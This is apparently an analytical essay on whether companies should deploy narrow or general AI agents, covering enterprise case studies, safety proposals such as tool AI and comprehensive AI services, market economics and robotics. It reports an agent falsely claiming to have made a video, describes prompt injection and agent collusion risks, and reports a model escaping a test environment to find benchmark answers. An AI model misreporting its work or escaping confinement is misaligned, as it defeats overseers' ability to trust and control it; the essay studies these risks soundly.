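In half of the 20 case studies, teams combined several models. Some paired a chemistry model with a general one. Others sent simple subtasks to small, cheap models and hard ones to more capable models. Software that chooses a suitable model for each request is called a router. According to *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, uses small, fine-tuned models to match freelancers to jobs and larger models for open-ended work.

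Routing can keep a company from using a model that is weak at a task, or from paying for a strong model where a weaker one would do. But the company then has to test the router as well as several models. Tetrate sells software that picks a model automatically, and its co-founder said at an industry event that it is not yet "fully there" in knowing which model suits which task. Its customers try automatic routing with one team first and extend it only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen.

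Giving each job its own agent keeps the jobs' rules and tools separate, but a request that involves two jobs then has to be handed from one agent to another. Splitting work can also stop an agent from reporting work it hasn't done. Bandara and colleagues had one agent write the specification for a video and then call a tool to make the video. The agent sometimes reported that it had made a video when none existed. After the split, the model only wrote the specification, and ordinary code made the video and reported the result.

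### Handing over to a person

Some teams in the case studies have a second model score how confident it is in each answer. An expert reviews the low-confidence answers, and the team also checks a random sample of the rest. This costs far less than reviewing everything, but it works only if the scores indicate which answers are wrong.

Suppose the refund program handles 1,000 requests a day and gets 20 wrong, and staff review the 100 with the lowest scores. If the scores are informative, those 100 might include 15 of the errors, leaving five that reach customers. If the scores are no better than chance, staff would find about two errors and miss about 18.

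Reviewers can also stop paying attention, particularly when they rarely find a mistake. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. This may be sensible if the users have learned which tasks the agent does well, but it means a company can't assume that someone reads every request for approval.

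Approval steps were relatively uncommon in the 6,003 public automation templates that Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, and so were fallback paths for when the model fails. The templates were for n8n, a platform for automating work across different apps, and they usually put the model inside a larger automation with ordinary program logic. A company might add approval steps and fallback paths before using a template, so the study doesn't show how often live systems lack them. But it suggests that the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed may be more careful than most.

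### How much independence companies allow

Estimates from late 2026 of how much autonomy companies give AI vary widely. Progress Software, which owns the data-analysis platform Domo, disclosed that only about 5 per cent of customers using its AI let agents run workflows automatically, while about 90 per cent mainly use them to explore and query data (商傳媒, *企業導入AI Agent真實現況曝光 僅5%放手自動化工作流程*, 2026, a Taiwanese news report). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own.

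These figures don't necessarily conflict. The first describes customers of one product, which people buy mainly to look at data. The second is about whether a company has any AI that can act alone. A company could answer yes because of one minor agent while restricting all its others.

Companies may also have become more cautious during the year. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, compares VentureBeat's July and August surveys of people whose organisations use autonomous agents. The share expecting to keep human approval for changes to live systems rose from 20 to 42 per cent. Each survey had its own self-selected respondents, and the August one had only 140, so some of the rise may come from who answered. Organisations that test AI features before release have good reason to keep a person involved, since 61 per cent of them had seen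 at least one feature pass the tests and then fail with customers in the past year.

### What the builders' choices show

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams make agents reliable mainly through the design of the whole system, rather than better models or training. Their interviews are good evidence that builders believe this, but much weaker evidence of how much the restrictions help.

The study covers only agents that reached users, so it would miss equally restricted agents that failed before release, even if there were many. In the full survey, which also covers prototypes and research systems, agents still in development tended to run for more steps without a person. The researchers believe teams tighten the limits before release, but agents with short, simple jobs may also be more likely to be released.

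Most teams would also have had trouble measuring how much their restrictions helped. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test tasks with known answers, and relied on user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring instead. A team would have to run the same model on the same requests with and without a restriction to measure its effect, and the study reports no such comparison. Some restrictions also have other purposes, such as keeping response times short.

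The restrictions have not solved the problem either. When respondents ranked their challenges, 38 per cent put "core technical performance" first, more than chose any other category. The researchers take this as a sign that reliability is the main obstacle, but the category also includes speed and the ability to serve more users, and the 38 per cent is only 11 people.

The sample may also not be typical. The researchers found participants largely through their own professional networks and events connected with Berkeley, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers recommend treating the results as evidence of how builders approach the problem, rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

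### When the model underneath changes

A company that restricts everything around a model still depends on the supplier, which can replace the model. Engineers write instructions, tool descriptions and tests to suit one model's behaviour. Suppose the refund program's old model always wrote an amount as "20.00" and the new one writes "£20". The payment function might reject every refund, even though the new model interprets customers' messages more accurately.

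Marshall reports how often such changes cause trouble. In October 2026 VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of these, 47 per cent said their company had replaced the model in a live system during the past year while keeping the rest of the application. The other figures cover only the companies that made a swap:

| Result of the swap | Share |
|---|---|
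| Took a few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| Took more than a month | 36% |
| Took almost no effort | 13% |
| New model did as well or better | 55% |
| Results got worse, so the company reworked the application or went back to the old model | 45% |

VentureBeat didn't ask which parts needed rework or why companies had switched. Some may have moved to a cheaper, weaker model, so the 45 per cent figure doesn't show how often an upgrade makes things worse. But Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, says executives often wrongly assume that a newer model will give better results. Box now tests each model together with the software around it.

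Fine-tuning adds work when a company switches models. PayPal fine-tuned a small model for a shopping agent during internal testing, which improved its accuracy, but not enough. The company later decided to fine-tune less, partly because it would have to repeat the work for each new model.

Some teams in Pan and colleagues' study kept an old model running beside the new one because the upgrade had broken their agents. So some of the 59 per cent that combine several models may do so because of trouble with upgrades, rather than to use each model for what it does best. Keeping an old model works only while its supplier offers it. In March 2026 GPT-4o was still the most common model in the customer data behind Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026), although OpenAI had already removed it from ChatGPT. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids this problem, but only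 three of the 20 teams in Pan and colleagues' study used open models, mainly to save money or to meet rules on sensitive data.

A forced model change is easier to manage when the job is narrow, because the shop has fewer tasks to retest. Steps that run in ordinary code, like the file submission in the podcast system, don't change with the model, but the shop would still need to check that the new model gives them the right input.

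## Is deploying narrow systems a sound safety strategy?

Companies narrow an agent's job mainly so that it does the job properly. Some AI safety researchers instead favour narrow systems to prevent disasters such as a large cyberattack, an engineered disease or people losing control of AI altogether. A restriction can serve one of these aims without serving the other.

Suppose the refund program gets 20 of its 1,000 daily requests wrong but can never pay out more than £50 per request. Its mistakes cost at most £1,000 a day. The office assistant also handles 1,000 requests a day and gets only one wrong, but it can use the company's bank account, and one mistake in 10,000 sends £20 million to a fraudster. That loss averages £2,000 a day, so the assistant's mistakes cost at least twice as much as the refund program's, even though it makes a twentieth as many. Because the £20 million mistake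 happens only about once in 27 years, the shop's records would probably make the assistant look safer for a long time.

A narrow system can also be reliable and dangerous. A program that only finds flaws in other people's software and writes attacks that exploit them is very narrow, and making it more reliable makes it more useful to criminals.

### Four proposals

A developer can limit a system's skills, goals, autonomy or access to tools and data, and the main proposals for safer, narrower AI differ in which of these they limit.

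Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 for building AI as a tool rather than an agent. *Tools versus agents*, a later discussion, quotes his definitions. Both kinds of system calculate which action would best serve some aim. An agent, which need not be a language model, then carries out the action, while a tool describes it to a person, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* repeats his example of Google Maps, which plans routes better than he can but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow them.

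In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed comprehensive AI services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time. In his example, a translation service may need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology to choose the right words, but its task ends when it has translated the text. Some services would build new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could, but the finished translator wouldn't need the ability to build AI.

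In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Aguirre wants governments to "close the gates" to systems with all three. Governments would cap the computation used to train and run any model, and would make developers of such systems strictly liable, meaning responsible for harm even without proof of carelessness. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system lacks one of the three properties. For example, a driverless car is autonomous but narrow, and a personal assistant may be autonomous and general but only modestly capable.

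*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. The system could help scientists, check actions that agents propose, and support research on more capable AI. Even a prediction can change events, as when an election forecast affects how people vote. The paper therefore suggests asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence.

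| Proposal | What it limits | What can stay broad |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Autonomy: the system recommends and a person acts | Skills and knowledge |
| AI services | Goals: each service has one task, with limited time and resources | Knowledge, and the abilities of the whole collection |
| Closing the gates | At least one of autonomy, generality and intelligence | The other two, under supervision |
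| Scientist AI | Goals and autonomy: the system explains and predicts | Knowledge of the world |

Tool AI, AI services and Scientist AI all allow a model to learn about every subject, so the evidence that broad training often improves a model is no argument against them.

But the limits may be hard to keep separate. Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that a highly general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. A company could turn a tool into an agent with a short program that carries out whatever the tool recommends.

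### Fewer ways to cause harm

The simplest argument for narrow systems has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system can cause harm only through the skills it has and the actions it can take.
2. A narrower system has fewer skills, fewer possible actions, or both.
3. A narrower system therefore has fewer ways to cause harm.

Limiting what a system can do may not remove its worst risk, because some ways of causing harm are far worse than others. If an office assistant has 58 tools and one of them can empty the bank account, removing the other 57 leaves that risk in place. Dangerous skills can also be narrow. Aguirre says that an expert AI system for virology should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and only answers questions. A specialised model may also be harmful outside its specialty, because narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect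 called emergent misalignment.

A supporter of narrow systems can accept all of this and favour regulating the dangerous specialities separately, as Aguirre suggests. The argument then supports removing the skills and permissions that could do the most damage, a more precise goal than making every system narrow.

Removing too much knowledge can also cause accidents. Driving is nominally a narrow task, and Aguirre notes that fairly small AI systems can do it with fair reliability, but that they need extensive knowledge of the world to become reliable enough for the road. A driving system without knowledge of parades or burst water mains is narrower but probably more dangerous. As a compromise, Aguirre suggests that a developer use perhaps half the computing budget for general training and the rest for training on a narrow range of tasks.

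### Easier oversight

A system with a bounded task is easier to supervise because people are more likely to know what a correct result looks like and to be able to see what information the system used. In Rohin Shah's 2019 summary of Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, each AI service would communicate through defined channels, so a supervisor could work out from its inputs what information it might have and see which other services it called. If a translation service called a payment service, the supervisor would have an obvious reason to investigate.

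Drexler also expects training to discourage unwanted planning. Optimising a translation system strongly for quality and speed would leave little room for computation that doesn't help it translate. Shah compares this to a racing car, which engineers optimise for speed and not for carrying passengers. But Shah doubts the argument covers systems that keep learning or planning while in use.

A bounded task can still have a dangerous result. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, describes a service that produces a plan to cure cancer. The service stops once it finishes the plan, but the plan might involve killing everyone or deceiving people who would try to stop it. A person who read the plan could reject it, but Dai imagines that someone in a hurry to build a general agent has removed the human-readable part and sends the plans straight to a machine. Shah replies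 that the danger is in the plan, not in the service, which should make it easier to find and fix, though he admits he can't really say why. Oversight therefore depends on people continuing to review the plans, as well as on the service being bounded.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, expects businesses to remove that step. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on how another AI carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. It might then combine the services and tell them to maximise shareholder value. Drexler instead expects senior people to keep authority over strategy, because quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

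Neither prediction is certain, but the quick shift from read-only agents to agents that change data gives some support to Ngo.

Bengio and colleagues would give much of the checking to a Scientist AI. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the system would block the action if the risk was too high. This could be faster than human checking, without the lapses that boredom causes, but the threshold for blocking is difficult to choose when harms are rare. Suppose agents propose a million actions a day, of which ten are seriously harmful. A check that catches 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones would stop about ten harmful actions and 10,000 harmless ones. The company would be tempted to loosen the threshold, which would let more harmful actions through.

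### Failures that stay local

A mistake spreads through whatever a system can change and through the people and programs that rely on its output. If a refund program can change only refund records, its mistakes can't corrupt the payroll. Similarly, Waymo contained its problem with construction zones by no longer using freeways, while the rest of its service continued.

This argument holds for many accidents but not for all harms, because people can still act on the information a system gives them even if the system itself can change very little. A virology system might only have access to a chat window, yet its answer could help someone start an epidemic.

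Separate systems can also share a cause of failure. If a bank runs fifty narrow agents on the same general model, a bad update to that model could affect all fifty at once.

### A security guarantee

In 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argued for designing agents for particular applications as a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent will read. Language models can't reliably distinguish these instructions from their owner's. If an agent can use any of its tools in response to anything it reads, hidden text might cause it to do anything its permissions allow.

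The group considers it unlikely that a general agent can be reliably guaranteed not to take harmful actions triggered by outside text while such text can still fool models. For a specific application, engineers can provide that guarantee by designing the surrounding software so that outside text can't trigger a harmful action even if it fools the model.

The refund program shows why a narrow job makes this possible. Its code could allow payments only to the customer's original card and never for more than the price of the order. If a customer's message got the model to try to send £5,000 to another account, the code would block the payment. The customer might still get the model to refund a lamp that isn't broken.

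Such a guarantee rules out some useful work. An assistant that carries out requests in incoming emails has to act on text from outside, so its owner would have to limit its actions, have someone approve them or accept the risk. The guarantee also depends on the software that confines the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Kimi K3, escaped from a test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online.

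The argument for narrowness that has the clearest mechanism depends on limiting a system's access rather than its skills. A refund program can run on a general model that can write malware and still have no way to send it to anyone.

### Can large jobs be divided?

Drexler's proposal depends on dividing large jobs into bounded tasks. Ngo objects that many jobs don't divide neatly, and uses his own critique as an example. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. It isn't obvious how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

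Ngo argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He is also concerned that people would have to specify or at least understand each service's role, while a network that learned its own internal divisions could perform better. He doesn't object to dividing a system into parts as such.

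Drexler's translation example is a partial reply. A service can have as much knowledge as its task needs, so an essay-writing service could understand the ideas, write the essay and then stop. But the service's safety then depends on its task having a natural end. Running a company for ten years is also a task, and a system that could do it would need long-term plans, wide access and the ability to handle almost any problem.

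Most of the case studies by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues describe fixed workflows, which shows that a lot of valuable work can be divided. However, companies probably chose jobs that were easy to divide, so these cases don't show that the rest of the economy could work this way. Handing work from one agent to another also adds errors, as in the example of the refund and the accounts correction.

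Ngo also expected that merging services that needed similar abilities would be more efficient, because people use the same mental abilities for most tasks. He thought a system that could learn new tasks quickly would have an advantage over services that needed retraining. Later developments fit these expectations well, since many companies now build agents for very different jobs on the same few general models. Drexler's separation of broad knowledge from a bounded task still describes many of these agents, because the company narrows the job even though the model is general.

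### Would one general system perform better?

Shah expects services to arrive before a single general agent, but also expects the agent to do better at most tasks once someone can build it. He bases the second prediction on the history of deep learning. In image recognition and language processing, a network trained to do a whole job usually came to outperform a system of hand-designed parts.

The evidence so far supports Shah more on training than on deployment. General language models overtook many older specialist models, and broad training usually helped robots that then practised a particular task. But giving a model every available tool often made it worse. Newer models may work better with many tools, and Shah was writing about much more capable systems than any in these tests.

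Even if Shah is right, his objection is about how well narrow systems perform, not how safe they are. A hospital might reasonably choose a collection of services that solves 90 per cent of cases over a general agent that solves 95 per cent, if the agent's failures could be much worse. The harder problem is that its competitors may not make the same choice. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that economic pressure favours agents.

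The order in which services are developed also matters. Dai worries that the services most useful for safety may need many other services to exist first, or may be impossible to build from narrow services. A service that assesses whether a new technology will harm society needs broad understanding and has little past data to learn from, while one that finds flaws in software can be much narrower. If the narrower kind is developed first, a world of narrow services could be dangerous for some time before the protective services exist.

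### When narrow services combine

Dai also asks what would stop someone from joining the services into a general agent, or using them to design one. Ngo thinks the most likely source of danger is the service that coordinates the others. To carry out arbitrary tasks, it would need broad knowledge, long-term plans and control over many specialized services. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all of their abilities to pursue that goal.

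Drexler replies that a group of agents need not behave like one agent with one goal. Services can compete, criticise each other's work and report suspicious requests, and he argues that people can easily disrupt collusion among them. Aguirre also supports combining AI and ordinary software into systems that are general and capable as a whole, provided people control the combination and no single part comes close to being a general agent.

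Limiting what each agent can do doesn't automatically limit what the agents can do together. Suppose one of the shop's agents can read customer records but can't contact anyone, and another can send emails but can't read records. Neither can leak customer data by itself, but together they can if a coordinator passes text from the first to the second. The shop therefore has to control what moves between the agents as well as what each one can do, and test the combination as a system with a wide scope.

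Ngo still grants that a collection of services would be significantly less likely than a general agent to cause an existential catastrophe. He disagrees partly about where researchers should spend their time. In his example, cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth lowers it by 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5 per cent risk by nine tenths lowers it by 4.5. If people will eventually build general agents anyway, research on making those agents safe could prevent more harm than research on services.

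That doesn't undermine the case for using narrow systems in the meantime. But Drexler himself warns in his report that advanced services could empower bad actors and help people build dangerous general agents, so the benefit may not last without other controls.

### Removing one dangerous skill

A developer could instead keep a general model and remove only its most dangerous skills. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company trained the model by reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of work together.

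The model's ability to hack grew during this training, although nobody had tried to teach it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to release, but kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux, with the software's normal protections switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. It had three attempts at each task. Constantin gives the scores:

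| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the version that kept the material scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, and the removal took away only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Most of the improvement in hacking evidently came from something else. General coding skill is the most likely source, since finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same understanding as finding one to exploit it.

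The difference may matter even less to an attacker, who can keep trying and needs only one success. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the two versions would succeed on about 54 and 43 per cent of single attempts, and both would solve more than 99 per cent of tasks within ten attempts. The gap would close more slowly in practice because real tasks vary in difficulty, but a patient attacker would make far more than three attempts.

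Moonshot's stated aim was not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is less than a promise to make the model harmless (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). The cuts did more to meet that limited aim than to make the model harmless. On Moonshot's test, they moved the model from above DeepSeek's open-weight rival to below it, and the company says that closed models already available for at least three months are better at hacking.

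The released model remains a strong coder. Moonshot reports a score of 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Measuring how much the cuts weakened ordinary coding would require giving the same test to the version without them. The cuts may also hurt defenders. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations find flaws in old software that rarely gets a security review.

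Removing more material might lower the hacking score further, but it would eventually mean removing ordinary programming too. A company that runs the model itself can avoid that trade-off by limiting access, because it can block suspicious requests, monitor use and update its safeguards. Moonshot has much less control over copies that other people download, and anyone with enough computing power could train a copy on the hacking material that the company left out.

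## Why does the market push towards general systems?

A company that prefers a narrow system for safety may still find a general one much cheaper. Economies of scope exist when one supplier can make several products for less than separate suppliers could. General AI models offer this saving because the developer pays to train the model once, and each new use needs only a little extra work, such as writing instructions and connecting tools.

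Suppose a specialised system costs $1 million to build, while a general model costs $20 million plus $0.1 million to adapt it to each use. In millions of dollars, the costs of covering n uses are:

specialists = n
general model = 20 + 0.1n

The two costs are equal at n = 22.2, so the general model is cheaper from 23 uses on. Real developers spend far more and serve far more uses. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a list of recent findings by the research group Epoch AI. Part of that pays for answering customers' requests, but hardly any single-purpose product could earn enough to cover a bill of that size.

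Once the general model exists, the $20 million it cost to build is already spent. The supplier's prices will recover some of that, but each customer pays only a small share, so a company with one job to do is choosing between using the general model for roughly $0.1 million and building a specialist for roughly $1 million. The specialist's better work has to be worth the extra $0.9 million. If it fails 2 percentage points less often over a million tasks, it avoids 20,000 failures, and is worth building only if each failure costs more than $45. Over 10,000 tasks, it avoids only 200 failures, so each would have to cost more than $4,500.

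The specialist model may not stay ahead long enough to recover its cost. With 500,000 tasks a year and failures that cost $45 each, it saves $0.45 million a year and breaks even after two years. If a new general model closes the gap after one year, the company has lost $0.45 million. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes, for example, how BloombergGPT did better than GPT-3 on financial tasks, but GPT-4 soon overtook it.

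### Rare jobs and a single interface

Many jobs are too rare for anyone to build a specialist system for them. If an office handles a certain foreign tax form 200 times a year, a $1 million specialist system would cost $1,000 per form over five years. An assistant that already reads documents and fills in spreadsheets may need only a paragraph of instructions. Without the general system, a person would have to do the job or it would not get done, so the general system can be worth using even if it is less reliable than a specialist system would have been.

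People also like having one place to ask for things. Hasan and colleagues describe a tool at Morgan Stanley that gives financial advisers a summary, a draft follow-up email and updated client records about forty seconds after a meeting ends. The same work used to take half an hour. But the tool depends on data pipelines, risk controls and an oversight group that the advisers never see. Hasan and colleagues argue that a simple interface moves complexity from the user to the organisation without removing it.

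A buyer who counts only the time users save will therefore underestimate the cost of each new use. If adapting the general model cost $0.6 million per use instead of $0.1 million, the model would be cheaper than specialists only for a buyer with at least 51 uses.

### Jobs with linked steps

A general system can also be more valuable when the steps of a job depend on one another. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled jobs in which a mistake at any step can ruin the product. The name comes from the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although its thousands of other parts worked. Leaving out capital, the expected output of a job with n tasks is

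E(y) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

Each q is the average share of its value that the product retains after that task, and B is the output per worker if every task is done perfectly. Because the qualities multiply, improving one task raises output more when the others are done well. In a job with ten tasks, raising one task's success rate from 80 to 90 per cent adds 9.1 points to the whole job's success rate if the other nine each succeed 99 per cent of the time, but only 3.9 points if they each succeed 90 per cent of the time.

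Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this model to AI. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which changes whether automating those is profitable. A company may therefore do best to automate several tasks together or none of them. *Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar result. Doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones, so workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few related tasks adds little output, and automating the rest adds more. Both results favour a seller whose system covers the whole group of tasks.

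The O-ring model alone doesn't favour generalists, though. If every step matters, a company should use the most reliable system for each one, and that may be a specialist. A general system gains its advantage when passing work between systems or people is costly.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, include this cost in their model. A person has to check the AI's work before taking over from it, but not between two steps that the AI does in a row. They give an example with three steps, measured in units of a worker's time:

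| Step | Doing it by hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the company considers each step separately, the first two are cheaper by hand and the third is cheaper with AI, at 4/0.9 = 4.4 units including repeated attempts. The total cost is 35.4 units. If the AI does all three steps and a worker checks only the final result, 25.7 per cent of attempts succeed, so the worker checks 3.9 attempts on average. At 4 units per check, the total is 15.6 units. The company therefore gives the AI a step at which it usually fails, because having a worker do that step would require an extra check.

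The example generously assumes that the worker always recognises a bad result and that every new attempt has the same chance of success. Li and colleagues' tests on business tasks cast doubt on both assumptions. Most failed attempts ended without any sign of trouble, and a model could fail the same task every time.

Demirer and colleagues also found signs of this pattern in real work. AI does consecutive steps more often than would be expected by chance, and companies are more likely to give AI a particular kind of step when it also does the neighbouring ones. The usage data come from Anthropic, so they can't show whether a set of specialised systems would have served these companies better.

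A company can also make its steps less dependent on one another. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) finds that a modular organisation, whose parts can make decisions separately, can adopt AI for individual tasks more easily. If the shop's refund desk and accounts department exchange information on a fixed form, each can use a different system.

### Systems that act for themselves

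Competition pushes companies to give AI systems more autonomy as well as more kinds of work. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the writer Gwern argues that people want results more than advice. A driver, for example, wants directions only as a means of reaching the destination.

Human approval also limits how fast a system can work. If the refund program takes 2 seconds and an employee's approval takes 58, making the program instantaneous speeds up the work by only 3 per cent, while dropping the approval makes it thirty times as fast.

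Approval becomes harder to justify as the program improves. At $30 an hour, 58 seconds of an employee's time costs 48 cents. If 2 per cent of refunds are wrong and the employee catches all of them, approval saves money when a mistake costs more than about $24. If only 0.2 per cent are wrong, a mistake has to cost more than about $240.

Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem should learn more from the same resources. And since an agent can always limit itself to giving advice, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

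That last step assumes an agent has learned when not to act, as the essay acknowledges. The models that did worse when given tools they didn't need had evidently not learned this.

The argument also supports autonomy more directly than wide scope. A trading program, for example, can act on its own even if all it does is trade. Autonomy and scope are still connected, because an agent that finds its own information and tools needs wider access than one that waits for instructions.

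Gwern acknowledges that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together could slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. The market has so far moved in the direction he predicted, including a shift away from read-only agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, says companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

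### One model for many robots

A company that wants to put robots to work usually has to build its own controls, data systems and models. Physical Intelligence wants to sell such companies a shared model instead, much as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to language models. In February 2026 it published results from two companies that already use its models in paid work (Physical Intelligence, 2026). Weave's robots fold laundry for customers in San Francisco, and Ultra's pack online orders in American warehouses.

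One of Ultra's robots worked a full shift with 96.4 per cent autonomy. If that figure is a share of working time, people helped for about 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Remote staff step in when a robot gets stuck, and recordings of their help become training data for the next model.

Both companies fine-tuned the shared model for their own jobs, so each new use still took some work. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the general model's training, repeated failed grasps at Weave fell by 42 per cent and human interventions fell by half.

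This shows that Weave's recordings helped Weave. The business case would be stronger if laundry recordings also helped robots pack boxes, because each new customer would then improve the product for the others. The training savings that Toyota Research Institute got from using many tasks make this plausible, but the two companies' results don't test it. Those results also come from the seller and its partners, and include no comparison with a single-task model.

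### The case for humanoids

The same reasoning applies to the design of a robot's body. Most buildings and tools suit people, so a humanoid robot could in principle do many jobs without changes to the workplace, and a factory could make one design in large numbers.

A humanoid robot could also spend less time idle than a single-purpose machine. A $30,000 machine that did one job for 2 hours a day, 300 days a year, would work 3,000 hours over five years and cost $10 per hour. A $60,000 humanoid that filled 12 hours a day with different jobs would work 18,000 hours over the same five years and cost $3.33 per hour.

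In *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, a commentary written with the investor Navin Chaddha, Minevich (2026) says that a multitrillion-dollar market depends on the answer. Differences in reliability alone could produce a range of costs almost that wide. In the example, the hourly cost of a humanoid rises from $3.33 to $33.33 if a person paid $30 an hour has to watch it all the time, but only to $6.33 if that person can look after ten.

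Thomas Black, a Bloomberg columnist, writes that humanoids' importance depends on whether companies can lower costs and improve dexterity (Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*). Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that they will do enough of either. He argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoids won't become dexterous however much investors spend on training them, and that two-legged robots aren't yet safe to stand near when they walk. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Brooks called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

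On cost, Brooks points out that machines that lift real loads can't shrink the way computer chips did. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his estimate that robots may be about four times as large as they need to be, which might eventually allow a fourfold cut in price. That would bring the $60,000 humanoid down to $15,000, but the saving would happen only once, whereas the price of computing has fallen for decades.

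Brooks expects plenty of robots called humanoids within fifteen years, but he thinks they won't look like people or today's humanoids. He objects mostly to the humanoid body, so a company could accept all his objections and still buy a shared model. Ultra does this with robots that fit into existing workstations.

The roboticist Matthew Mason argued for specialists at a robotics conference in 2026. In *Should robots be generalists or specialists?*, Mason (2026) pictures every possible task as a point in a space, and each robot or animal as a region covering the tasks it can do. The human and octopus regions overlap, but each species can do tasks the other can't. A robot with every human ability would still be unable to do some tasks, and Mason expects specialists to remain useful even if such a robot is built.

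### Falling prices

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has fallen about 13-fold a year (summarised in Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of advanced science questions for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question.

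The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 4.7-fold a year. A company whose job needed only the abilities of a two-year-old model would therefore see its costs fall more slowly than the headline rate.

For most jobs, the fall in prices favours general models because it shrinks how much a specialist can save. If a general model costs 10 cents per task and a small specialist costs 1 cent, the specialist saves $90,000 over a million tasks. If both prices fall 13-fold, it saves about $6,900. Collecting examples, training the specialist and testing it takes people's time, which probably won't get cheaper nearly as fast.

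The price of a test score leaves out the cost of the repeated attempts, checks and corrections that go into finished work. One reader of the article suggested that investors may also be paying for part of the fall in price by covering AI companies' losses. Estimates of the fall also vary with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

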